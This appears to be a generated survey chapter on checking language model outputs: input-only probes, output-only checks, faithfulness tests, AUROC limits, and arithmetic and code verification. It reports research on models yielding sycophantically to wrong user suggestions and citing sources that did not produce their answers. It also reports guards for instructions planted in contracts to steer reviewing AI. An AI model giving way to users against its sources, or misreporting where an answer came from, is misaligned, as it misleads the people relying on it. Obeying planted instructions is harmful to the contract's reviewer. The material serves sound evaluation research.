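# Checking language model outputs: input-only, output-only and faithfulness checks

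## What a check can see: the input, the output or the link between them

A large language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People use these models to summarise documents, write software and answer questions about contracts or medicine. Wrong answers are often as fluent as right ones, and users seldom have the correct answer to compare them with. Researchers have therefore built many *checks*, which are procedures that return a verdict or a score on a model's answer without access to the correct answer.

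Software testers faced this difficulty long before language models and named it the oracle problem. An oracle is the part of a test that decides whether the output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains the problem with a function that should report whether a year is a leap year. The function correctly returns false for 1900, because a century year must be divisible by 400, but a tester can confirm this only by knowing the rule. For most real programs, nobody knows the right outputs in advance, so testers use partial substitutes. They may write an assertion, which is a condition every output must meet, such as that any year reported as a leap year is divisible by 4. They may also compare two related runs of one program, or run two programs that should agree. These substitutes catch some faults and miss others. For example, a function that wrongly reports 1900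 as a leap year passes the assertion, because 1900 is divisible by 4.

Checks on language models are partial in the same way, and which errors they can catch depends first of all on what they examine.

### The contract example

A user pastes a contract into the prompt. Its termination clause requires 60 days' notice. The user asks how much notice the contract requires and says it is probably 30 days. The model answers 30 days and cites the contract.

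Models differ widely in how often they give way to users like this. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave several models factual questions with a suggested answer that conflicted with the model's own. Half of the suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the user and an outside source each backed a different wrong answer, models that changed their answers more often chose the one from whichever looked more trustworthy, usually the source. A model with the contract in front of it should therefore prefer the clause more often than not, although it does not in the example.

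### Three classes of check

Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for the answer, *f* for the model and *v* for the verdict of a check.

An *input-only check* computes *v(x)*. Its result depends on the prompt and the model's internal state after reading it, but not on the answer. For the contract question, it could warn that the prompt contains two conflicting numbers, or that the model tends to fail on prompts like this one. It would give the same warning if the model had answered 60.

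An *output-only check* computes *v(y)*, or *v(y₁, …, yₖ)* when the model answers several times, without comparing any answer with the prompt or a source. "30 days, under the termination clause" is grammatical, has a number with a unit, and includes a citation, so it passes a test of form. Asking ten times may help, since a split between seven answers of 30 and three of 60 is a reason for suspicion. But if all ten answers give 30, a check on agreement flags nothing, even if 30 is wrong. A wrong answer that the model gives with high probability in every sample is a *repeated confident error*.

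A *faithfulness check* examines the link between input and output. It computes *v(x, y)*, or it needs *f* run again on altered inputs. There are three kinds:

- *Grounding* is whether the source text supports what the answer asserts. Here a comparison with the clause is enough: 60 is not 30.
- *Cross-input consistency* is whether answers to related inputs stand in the relation they should. Delete the user's remark and ask again. If the model now answers 60, its first answer depended on something that has no bearing on what the contract requires.
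- *Explanation faithfulness* is whether a stated explanation reports what in fact produced the answer. The model offered the contract as its basis. Change the clause to 45 days, keep the remark and run the model again; if it still answers 30, the number did not come from the clause.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran this kind of test on an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers copied four words of that answer into another passage in the prompt, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt. On one set of Wikipedia-based questions, the citation moved in 52 of 371 cases. Khan and Bhuyan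 count these citations as unfaithful. The test shows only that the citation follows matching words, which nobody could have learned by reading the first answer. The model may still have taken that answer from the Ledger article.

### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

Most checks give each answer a score, higher for a more suspect answer, and someone has to choose the threshold above which answers are flagged. Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four right ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches two of the wrong answers. It fails to flag the wrong answer at 0.4 (a *miss*) and flags the right answer at 0.7 (a *false alarm*). Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm but adds a second miss.

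When researchers want a figure that does not depend on the threshold, they usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the check scores a random wrong case as more suspect than a random right one. The seven answers above form twelve pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher score in ten of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. Random scoring gives about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

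A check can have a good AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a check that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones raises 135 alarms, of which 95 are false.

### Probes and other borderline cases

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state, for every token at every layer of the network. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from those numbers. A linear probe, which is a common kind, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and uses the logistic function to convert the sum to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if the hidden state is (2, −1, 0.5) and the weights are (0.8, 0.5, −0.4), the sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.9, which the logistic function converts to about 0.71. Researchers fit the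 weights on cases whose outcome they know and then test the probe on others. The trained probe can be used on cases whose outcome is unknown.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, recorded the hidden state of a small model, Qwen3-4B, at the last token of each of 444 programming tasks, before the model had written anything. A probe on that state, a list of 2,560 numbers, predicted whether the model's program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881 on tasks held back from training. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. After Di Cicco subtracted the linear effect of length from every number, the probe still reached 0.842, so most of the signal came from something else, which remains unidentified. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it, which *Geometry of Confabulation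 and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats as a separate question.

A probe that reads the model's state at the last prompt token is an input-only check, because the prompt and the model's fixed weights together determine that state. If the model writes twenty programs for one task, twelve right and eight wrong, the probe gives all twenty the same score.

Whether a probe is an input-only check depends on which token it is applied to. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compares probes at the last prompt token with probes at the last token of the finished answer, and *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) makes the same distinction between detection before and after the answer. A probe at the end of the answer can score two answers to one prompt differently. Its verdict has the form *v(x, y)* because the model's state at that point combines prompt and answer,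 but only the training labels determine which relation between the two it tests. A probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, which are already part of the output, so it is just outside the input-only class. It reached an AUROC of 0.758 on 412 responses that had not yet stated an answer by then, 45 of which turned out wrong. It could also partly distinguish between two answers to the same question, which an input-only check cannot do.

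A check that measures agreement between repeated samples is output-only. Every sample depends on the prompt, but the check only compares *y₁* to *yₖ* with one another and doesn't use *x*. A check that averages token probabilities, the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote, is also output-only. Those probabilities depend on the prompt too, but averaging them doesn't test whether the words match the contract. A check that runs the model on an altered prompt is not output-only, because its verdict depends on how the answer should respond to the change.

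The last borderline case is the *judge*, a language model asked to assess an answer. A judge that receives only the answer is an output-only check, while one that also receives the contract is a grounding check. Mughal and Bilal make a related point about software testing. They argue that the label "LLM-as-a-judge" describes how a verdict was reached but gives no reason to trust it. To decide whether to trust the verdict, one has to ask what the judge could base it on.

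### Truth, grounding, explanation faithfulness and plausibility

Even a check that works perfectly establishes only the property it tests, and researchers often run four properties together.

Truth is agreement with the world. Suppose the parties later signed an amendment that cut the notice period to 30 days, and the user did not paste it in. The answer "60 days" would then be grounded but false, and the correct answer, "30 days", would be ungrounded. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the two standards formally by splitting an answer into claims. The answer fails the grounding standard if the reference text does not support every claim. It fails the truth standard only if some claim contradicts the reference text or is a specific assertion that is false. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference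 text therefore fails the grounding standard but passes the truth standard.

A judge can flag very different answers depending on whether it is asked about support in a reference or about factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 300 answers from another model against short reference answers, which a check in ordinary use would not have. A human annotator had accepted 147 of the 300 as factually correct. When the instructions asked for support in the reference, the judge flagged 144 of those 147 and all the wrong answers. When the instructions asked about factual correctness, the same judge, given the same answers and references, flagged 40 correct answers and missed 17 wrong ones.

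Explanation faithfulness can fail even when an answer is true and grounded. If a user says the period is probably 60 days, and the model simply repeats that and cites the contract, the citation misreports where the answer came from, even though the answer is true and the clause supports it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have used the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then looked for a document to match. The output is the same in both cases. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and causally influenced it.

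Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. The contract answer, for example, is plausible to anyone who does not open the contract. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate plausibility from faithfulness. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They write that it may be the worst case of all if the explanation is convincing but does not reflect how the model reached its prediction.

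These confusions are easy to make because the terms have more than one meaning. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "faithfulness" to mean that an output agrees with the instructions and the supplied text and does not contradict itself. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) records a second use, in which "faithfulness" means accurately representing the model's internal reasoning. The meaning of "hallucination" also varies. *HalluLens* (2025) reserves it for text inconsistent with the prompt or the training data, so a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data makes a factual error but does not hallucinate.

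Truth and grounding at least allow a direct comparison with something, if one can get hold of it. Explanation faithfulness does not. As Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out, nobody can directly observe a model's decision process, so every test of it relies on a proxy, and different proxies can lead to different conclusions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes one: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Finding out whether the prediction came true means running the model again. (Monitorability, how well an observer can predict a stated property of the model's behaviour from its written reasoning, is a neighbouring idea.)

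Passing checks on some properties does not establish that another property holds. Oh and Jin (2026) argue this in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* for models that scientists use to study nature. A model may predict outcomes accurately, and an explanation may describe the model accurately, but even together these do not show that nature works the way the model does. Similarly, an answer of "60 days" that the contract clause supports and that really came from the clause is still false if the parties have amended the contract.

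### Output-focused and process-focused evaluation

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a related distinction. He calls an evaluation output-focused to the extent that it examines the product, and process-focused to the extent that it examines whatever made it. For example, someone judging a string theory textbook could read it and try to follow the claims, which is output-focused, or look into the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it, which is process-focused.

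This division into input, output and link does not match the three classes. Comparing the answer with the contract is output-focused, although it checks the link between input and output. Testing whether the citation reports the real cause of the answer is process-focused, and a probe on the hidden state is largely process-focused too.

Carlsmith expects most real evaluation to combine judging the output with judging the process that produced it. In his example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent a story that good. A superintelligent Bob could invent one, so the same story from him would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's code review may catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee has hidden on purpose, so it matters whether the manager has grounds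 for trusting the employee. The value of agreement across samples also depends on the process. Ten answers of "30 days" are evidence for 30 days only to the extent that the model, when wrong, tends to be wrong in different ways each time.

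## Checks that read only the input

An input-only check can run before the model has written anything, usually in one pass over the prompt. The system can then use the result to refuse the request, ask the user for missing information or send the prompt to a stronger model. Developers use these checks to screen for prompts that should not get a direct answer and to predict whether the model will succeed on the rest.

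### Screening prompts

A company that deploys a model to answer questions about contracts may want it to reject all other requests, but nobody can collect examples of every other kind of request. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) addresses this with two models. A small classifier assigns each request to one of the known kinds. When its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a larger model receives the request with a short list of the most likely kinds, and either picks one or labels the request out of scope. The researchers trained the larger model on ordinary in-scope requests, each paired with a list that lacked the right kind, so that "out of scope" became the correct reply. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) also builds its filter from in-scope data alone, and warns that wrongful rejections may affect some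 topics and groups of users more than others.

The other side of a deal often writes the contract, and may include instructions meant to steer the software that reviews it. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven guards, which are small classifiers trained to spot such instructions. Individual guards wrongly flagged from 0 to 92% of 683 ordinary commercial contracts. The guard with no false alarms was no better than chance at telling a contract with a planted instruction from the same contract without it. The best guard at this task had an AUROC of about 0.9, but it flagged 15% of the ordinary contracts and also reacted to harmless insertions.

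Length contributes to the false alarms because most of these guards read a contract in pieces of 512 tokens and flag the whole document if any piece exceeds the threshold. A guard that wrongly flagged 2% of pieces, each independently, would flag 55% of clean contracts that are 40 pieces long. General-purpose language models did much better. With written instructions on what to look for, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged none of the ordinary contracts. When the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 screened first and Opus reviewed only what Haiku had flagged, the pair caught 90% of the planted instructions at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone.

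Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, distinguish three reasons a model may be unable to answer a question: the question omits necessary information, such as a quantity in a maths problem; the supplied text omits it; or nobody knows the answer. They trained probes at the last prompt token of six open models, using two datasets for each reason. Probes trained on one set of incomplete maths problems separated unanswerable from answerable questions in the other with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97. Transfer between the two datasets with incomplete passages gave 0.77 to 0.90. Probes trained on questions that nobody can answer transferred poorly to maths. However, those questions also differ from ordinary ones in vocabulary, and a classifier using only word frequencies identified them with an AUROC of 0.94, so a high score on them is weak evidence about the model's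 internal state.

Conversations were harder to check, since a user may ask about the notice period first and paste the contract two messages later. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which the necessary facts arrive one message at a time. In 74 to 98% of these conversations, probes trained on single questions signalled one or two messages too early that the model had enough information. Probes trained on conversations did better, but no better than a classifier that used the frequencies of the user's words.

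*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) finds a direction in a model's activations that tracks whether a question can be answered. The strongest rival method did slightly better on the dataset its training examples came from, but the direction generalized better to other datasets. Pushing the activations along this direction also made the model decline to answer, which is evidence that the model uses the information.

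### False premises

A question can look ordinary but have a false premise, such as a request for some property of a thing that does not exist. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model confidently invented answers to 69% of 110 false-premise questions and declined the other 31%. It declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so general caution does not explain those refusals.

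In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) used real questions from Reddit, half of them with a false premise. Both kinds of question come from the same source, which makes the test harder than most. Word counts detected false premises with an AUROC of only 0.59. Probes on the prompt's last token reached 0.69 to 0.78 across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Asking the model directly whether the premise was sound gave at most 0.67, and the probabilities of the words in its answer gave 0.58 or less. The models answered false-premise questions about as confidently as sound ones.

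Wagner then told one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, to point out false assumptions instead of answering. It objected to 74% of the false premises, but also to 57% of the sound questions. When the model received this instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe ranked as most suspect, it objected to 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. About a quarter of the questions in the original collection have a false premise. At that rate, roughly 30% of the model's objections would be justified if it received the instruction for every question, and 50% if it received it only for the questions the probe flagged. Even when the model explicitly objected to a false premise, its objection matched the reference correction only about half the time.

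Even a perfect check for answerability lets through questions that the model then gets wrong. Wagner found that answerability scores hardly distinguish these questions from the ones the model gets right, so predicting whether the model will answer correctly requires a check trained for that purpose.

### P(IK): estimating success before there is an answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know". This is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer.

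The researchers gave the model an extra output for P(IK), read it at the last token of the question, and fine-tuned the whole network. To make the training data, they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so that P(IK) would approach the success rate of 2/3.

The P(IK) classifier, trained on trivia with a 52-billion-parameter model, separated trivia questions the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong with an AUROC of 0.864. It reached 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Adding three tasks other than GSM8K to the training data raised the GSM8K figure to 0.752. On unfamiliar tasks, the classifier's probability estimates were also poorly calibrated, and mostly too low.

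P(IK) depends partly on the material in the prompt. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. An input-only check can therefore detect that the prompt contains a contract, but it cannot check whether the answer will agree with that contract.

Despite its name, P(IK) can be high when a model is only guessing. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four, so it would have a high P(IK) even if it didn't know what a composite number is.

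A classifier like this could also be estimating how hard a question is in general. To test this, the researchers compared two models of equal size but different training data on the 1,476 trivia questions that exactly one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was 5 to 7 percentage points higher on the questions only it answered correctly than on those only the other did. On this evidence, a small part of the signal is specific to the model.

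### The question-only probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, left the model itself unchanged and looked for a forecast of success in its activations. They recorded the activations *h* at the last token of each prompt, let the model answer, and marked the answer right or wrong. Then they averaged *h* over the questions with right answers and over those with wrong answers. The difference between the two averages is a direction:

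*w* = mean(correct) − mean(incorrect)

The score of a new question is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint *c* between the two means:

score(*h*) = (*h* − *c*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

Here ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. Suppose there are only two activations, with a mean of (3, 1) for correct answers and (−1, −2) for incorrect ones. Then *w* is (4, 3), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (1, −0.5). A new question with *h* = (2, 1) differs from the midpoint by (1, 1.5), so its score is (4 × 1 + 3 × 1.5)/5 = 1.7. The positive score puts the question on the side of the correct answers, and a check based on this method would flag questions with low scores.

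The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found the direction using only trivia questions, then applied it to other subjects. They compared it with two baselines. The first was the model's own stated confidence, given as a percentage. The second was an *assessor*, a classifier that predicts a model's success from the text of the question, without access to the model's activations.

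| Test questions | Probe's AUROC, lowest to highest of six models | Difference from the better baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, held back from training | 0.734 to 0.826 | −0.055 to +0.067 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680 to 0.825 | +0.057 to +0.116 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.732 to 0.880 | +0.069 to +0.216 |
| Simple sums | 0.782 to 0.858 | −0.078 to +0.348 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586 to 0.770 | −0.036 to +0.105 |
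| GSM8K word problems | 0.499 to 0.601 | −0.099 to +0.020 |

These differences come from the results table in *No Answer Needed*. The paper's text gives larger margins for some subjects, such as 10 to 22 points for birth years. The assessor beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but the probe always did better on birth years and cities. This suggests that the assessor had learned which trivia topics the models tend to get wrong, while the activations contained information that still applied when the topics changed. As few as 160 trivia questions were enough to find a useful direction. Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, which had some of the lowest scores.

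On GSM8K the probe was close to chance. The evidence suggests that a direction learned from trivia does not fit maths, rather than that the activations contain no forecast for multi-step reasoning. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same dataset, the probes did reasonably well on every dataset. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on maths results in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the AUROC averaged 0.84 over three maths datasets, including GSM8K. On programming tasks, their probes scored between 0.67 and 0.91, depending on the model.

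Longer reasoning makes the forecast harder. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran one model, GPT-OSS-20B, at three levels of reasoning effort and took the majority answer of five samples. Its accuracy on maths rose from 86.6% at the lowest level to 92.0% at the highest, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reading the same activations reached 0.76 at the highest level, so the activations still held information that the linear probe could no longer extract well.

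Such forecasts can already save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to route each problem to one of several models, and matched the best single model's accuracy on one maths benchmark at up to 70% lower cost.

### Shortcuts in the question

A predictor can do well by recognising the kind of question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe three ways this happens:

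- **Domain.** If a model is good at science and bad at history, a predictor can flag every history question.
- **Question type.** Random guessing gets at least half of all two-option questions right and almost no open-ended ones, so a predictor can simply trust the two-option questions.
- **Faulty labels.** A dataset may list only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field and mark other correct answers wrong. The predictor then learns which questions have incomplete answer keys.

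Seo and colleagues estimate the size of the effect by subtraction. Let *A* be a predictor's AUROC:

*A*(model side) ≈ *A*(question and model side) − *A*(question side)

The first term on the right comes from a probe on the model's activations, which mix both kinds of information. The second comes from a classifier trained to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly, using the output of sBERT, a text-embedding model with only 22.7 million parameters. The classifier doesn't use Llama's activations, so its predictions must come from the question. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

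The highest figure came from ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, where a probe on Llama's activations scored 0.888 and the question-side classifier scored 0.826. The difference of 0.062 is attributed to the model side. When the researchers split the data again so that no domain appeared in both training and test questions, the probe fell to 0.703 and the question-side classifier to 0.576, a difference of 0.128. On Explain, a dataset that calls for longer answers, the same change lowered the probe's score from 0.847 to 0.686 and the difference from 0.153 to 0.067.

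The remainder is a rough measure. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so where the question alone gives 0.83, the activations can add at most 0.17, however much information they contain. Information found in both the question and the activations also counts only toward the question's score. The drops in the probe's own score are easier to interpret, because they show how much of a published AUROC may disappear when the topics change.

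A shortcut can still be useful. If the model really is worse at history and users keep asking the same mix of questions, it helps to flag history questions, though the flag doesn't show which history answers are wrong.

### Past results and training data

If much of a model's forecast of its own correctness comes from the question, a different model should be able to make the same forecast. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned language models on records of which questions a target model had answered correctly. In their "answerless" setting, the predictor receives the question and the target's name but no answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama3-70B predicted whether it would answer correctly with 77.6% accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama3-70B, reached 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues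 conclude that models have little privileged knowledge of whether they will be right.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always forecast success would score about as well as either model. Equal accuracy could mean that the two had learned the same thing or that both had learned little. The results of Kadavath and colleagues, and the probe's advantage on unfamiliar subjects, suggest that some model-specific information exists, but it probably adds little to what anyone could predict from the question.

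Models tend to fail on the same questions, so other models' results also help a predictor. Xiao and colleagues trained one predictor on the results of eight models. Without seeing the answers, it was about 2 percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on one model each. Its accuracy rose by another 7 points when it could also see which option the target model had chosen, and rose further when it could see the full wording of the answer. Input-only checks can't make either of these last two gains because they don't see the answer.

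Another possible predictor is how often the words of the prompt occur in the training data. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens behind the open RedPajama models and counted how often each sequence of one to five tokens from a question occurs there. Questions made of more common sequences got somewhat better answers, with an AUROC of about 0.6. When the model only had to copy an answer from a supplied passage, the question's counts did not predict answer quality. Frequency is a crude guide because many sequences in a question have little to do with the fact it asks for, such as "Published on Feb" in a question about who wrote the *Communist Manifesto*. Adding counts for both question and answer to the model's token probabilities improved detection modestly, but that check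 also requires the output.

### The AUROC ceiling

If a model answers prompt *x* wrongly in a fraction *p(x)* of samples, an input-only check gives the right and wrong answers the same score, so it can only rank prompts. Better probes and more training data cannot remove this limit.

The best input-only score ranks prompts by *p(x)*. Take two prompts, *a* and *b*, with *p(a)* greater than *p(b)*, and draw one answer to each. The chance that *a*'s answer is wrong and *b*'s is right is *p(a)*(1 − *p(b)*), and the chance of the reverse is *p(b)*(1 − *p(a)*). The first is larger by *p(a)* − *p(b)*. When exactly one answer is wrong, it is therefore more often the answer to *a*, so a check does best to score *a* as more suspect. This holds for every such pair of prompts, so no input-only score can have a higher AUROC than *p(x)*.

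Suppose three equally common prompts have error rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Ten answers to each give 15 wrong answers (9, 5 and 1) and 15 right ones (1, 5 and 9), which form 225 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. A check that scores each prompt by its exact error rate gives the wrong answer the higher score in 9 × 14 + 5 × 9 = 171 pairs. In another 9 + 25 + 9 = 43 pairs, both answers are to the same prompt, so they tie and each pair counts as half. The AUROC is (171 + 21.5)/225, or about 0.86.

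If all three prompts have an error rate of 0.5, right and wrong answers are distributed identically across them, so every input-only score has an AUROC of 0.5 and separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

For any set of prompts, the same counting gives

highest AUROC = 1/2 + *D* / (4*e*(1 − *e*))

where *e* is the average error rate and *D* is the average difference, ignoring sign, between the error rates of two prompts drawn independently. In the first example *e* is 0.5 and *D* is 0.356, which again gives 0.86. The ceiling can be low even when some prompts are much riskier than others. If half of the prompts have an error rate of 10% and the other half 2%, it is about 0.68.

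The ceiling on a published figure depends on what the researchers were predicting. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero. Each prompt then has one fixed answer, so *p(x)* is 0 or 1 and the ceiling is 1. Kadavath and colleagues sampled at random, but for the AUROC they labelled each question by whether more than half of its samples were right. Each question therefore had a single label, and a perfect score was again possible. Their 0.864 measures how well P(IK) sorts questions, and it would be lower for sorting individual answers.

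### What the first reasoning tokens add

A check must read some of the output to get past the ceiling. The probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* gives an idea of how much this helps. It reads the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and its AUROC on logic questions was 0.758. Much of that reflects question difficulty, since prompt length and the number of proof steps alone gave 0.686 on the same responses.

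A second experiment with 1,164 new questions isolated the contribution of those tokens. The baseline scored 0.709 using facts about the question, the probabilities of the first 48 tokens and the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. Adding the internal states over the first 48 tokens raised the score by 0.049 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.089).

The gain was clearer between answers to the same question, where an input-only check gives the same score to both. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the probe ranked the right one higher 74% of the time. Much of this seems to come from how soon each answer reached its conclusion. In most pairs the wrong answer did so first, and the probe did well on those pairs but hardly better than chance on the rest. A classifier using only the word frequencies of the same text did equally well, so detecting the difference did not require the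 activations. On GSM8K, the probe ranked the right answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs, which is too close to chance to show that the first tokens helped.

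## Checks that read only the output: form, execution and proof

A check on the answer itself can separate right and wrong answers to the same prompt, as long as the error shows in the text. Most such checks are ordinary programs that need no language model and always return the same verdict on the same text. They range from a test for a missing bracket to the verification of a mathematical proof:

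| Check | What the program parses | What it tests | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | A data format such as JSON | Required fields, types and ranges | Other software can process the answer |
| Lexical pattern | The raw text | Presence or absence of certain strings | The text contains, or lacks, those strings |
| Contradiction | Claims about the same thing | Whether they agree | The compared claims do not conflict |
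| Arithmetic | Equations in the text | Whether both sides have the same value | The equations hold for the numbers tried |
| Execution | Source code | Syntax, sometimes types, then whether the program finishes | The program runs on the inputs tried |
| Proof checking | A formal statement and its proof | Whether every step obeys the rules of the logic | The statement follows from the axioms and definitions |

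### Format, wording and contradictions

Software that stores contract terms might require an answer in JSON, a text format with named fields. One field must hold a whole number for the notice period, and another the name of a clause. "About a month" fails as a notice period, and a stricter rule could also reject negative numbers, but 30 and 60 both pass.

Lexical checks search for particular strings. The phrase "your code here" in a finished program is strong evidence that part of it is missing. Hedges such as "probably" are much weaker evidence of an error, and searching for them misses wrong answers stated with confidence.

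A contradiction check requires two claims about the same thing. If an answer gives a period as 30 days and later as 60, at least one figure is wrong, and a program can detect this without knowing which. Agreement between the claims is much weaker evidence that they are correct, because an answer can repeat the same wrong figure throughout.

### Recomputing the arithmetic

A program can test an equation by evaluating both sides, which should have the same value. If a solution contains (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*², substituting *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 gives 9 on the left and 5 on the right, so the equation is not true in general.

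Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, ran this test while the model was still writing. Their program uses regular expressions (text patterns) to find newly completed equations. It splits a chain such as *a* = *b* = *c* into *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*. It skips definitions and equations whose two sides contain different variables, since *x*² + 2*x* + 1 = 0 is usually a condition to solve rather than a claim about every *x*. SymPy, a computer algebra library, then evaluates both sides, substituting sample numbers for any variables.

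Each check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time and runs alongside the model. If the two sides differ, the system discards what the model has written since the faulty step, adds a remark that the step is wrong, and lets the model continue. The remark can include the two conflicting values but not the correct step. The system intervenes at most three times per question.

The researchers tested three open models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts at each problem. With corrections, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B, and answers used 6 to 7% more tokens. To locate the gains, the researchers also ran the checker on finished answers from the unassisted models. Among answers with a flagged equation, accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points higher when the model had received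 corrections. Among the rest, it hardly changed. About 82% of Qwen3-30B's net gain came from problems that the unassisted model solved on some but not all attempts, so the corrections mostly prevented slips in work the model could already do.

The checker tests each equation without reference to the problem. If the problem asks for the integral of *x*·e^*x* and the model correctly integrates *x*·e^(−*x*), every equation holds but the answer is wrong. The checker also misses errors in the prose and in equations it skips.

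### Running the code

Code can be tested in stages. A parser checks whether the text is syntactically valid. For languages with declared types, a compiler also checks whether each function receives the kind of value it expects. Running the program then shows whether it finishes without an error on the inputs tried. Later stages catch faults that earlier ones miss. For example, Python's parser accepts a program that calls an undefined function, and the fault appears only when that line runs.

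A program can run without errors and still return the wrong result. Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list, the middle value after sorting, and the model writes one that returns the mean. The function parses, compiles and runs, but given 1, 2 and 9, it returns 4 instead of 2.

### AutoPyVerifier: learning a small set of checks

*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) automates the choice of which of these tests suit a given task. It starts from model outputs labelled as successes or failures and searches for a few short Python functions that together predict the labels.

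A language model first writes several candidate sets. The system keeps all sets in a graph, where each set points to the revised versions made from it, and repeatedly chooses one to revise. It picks the set with the highest value of

F1 + *α*·√(log(1 + *T*) / (1 + *t*)) − *β*·*m* + *γ*·*g*

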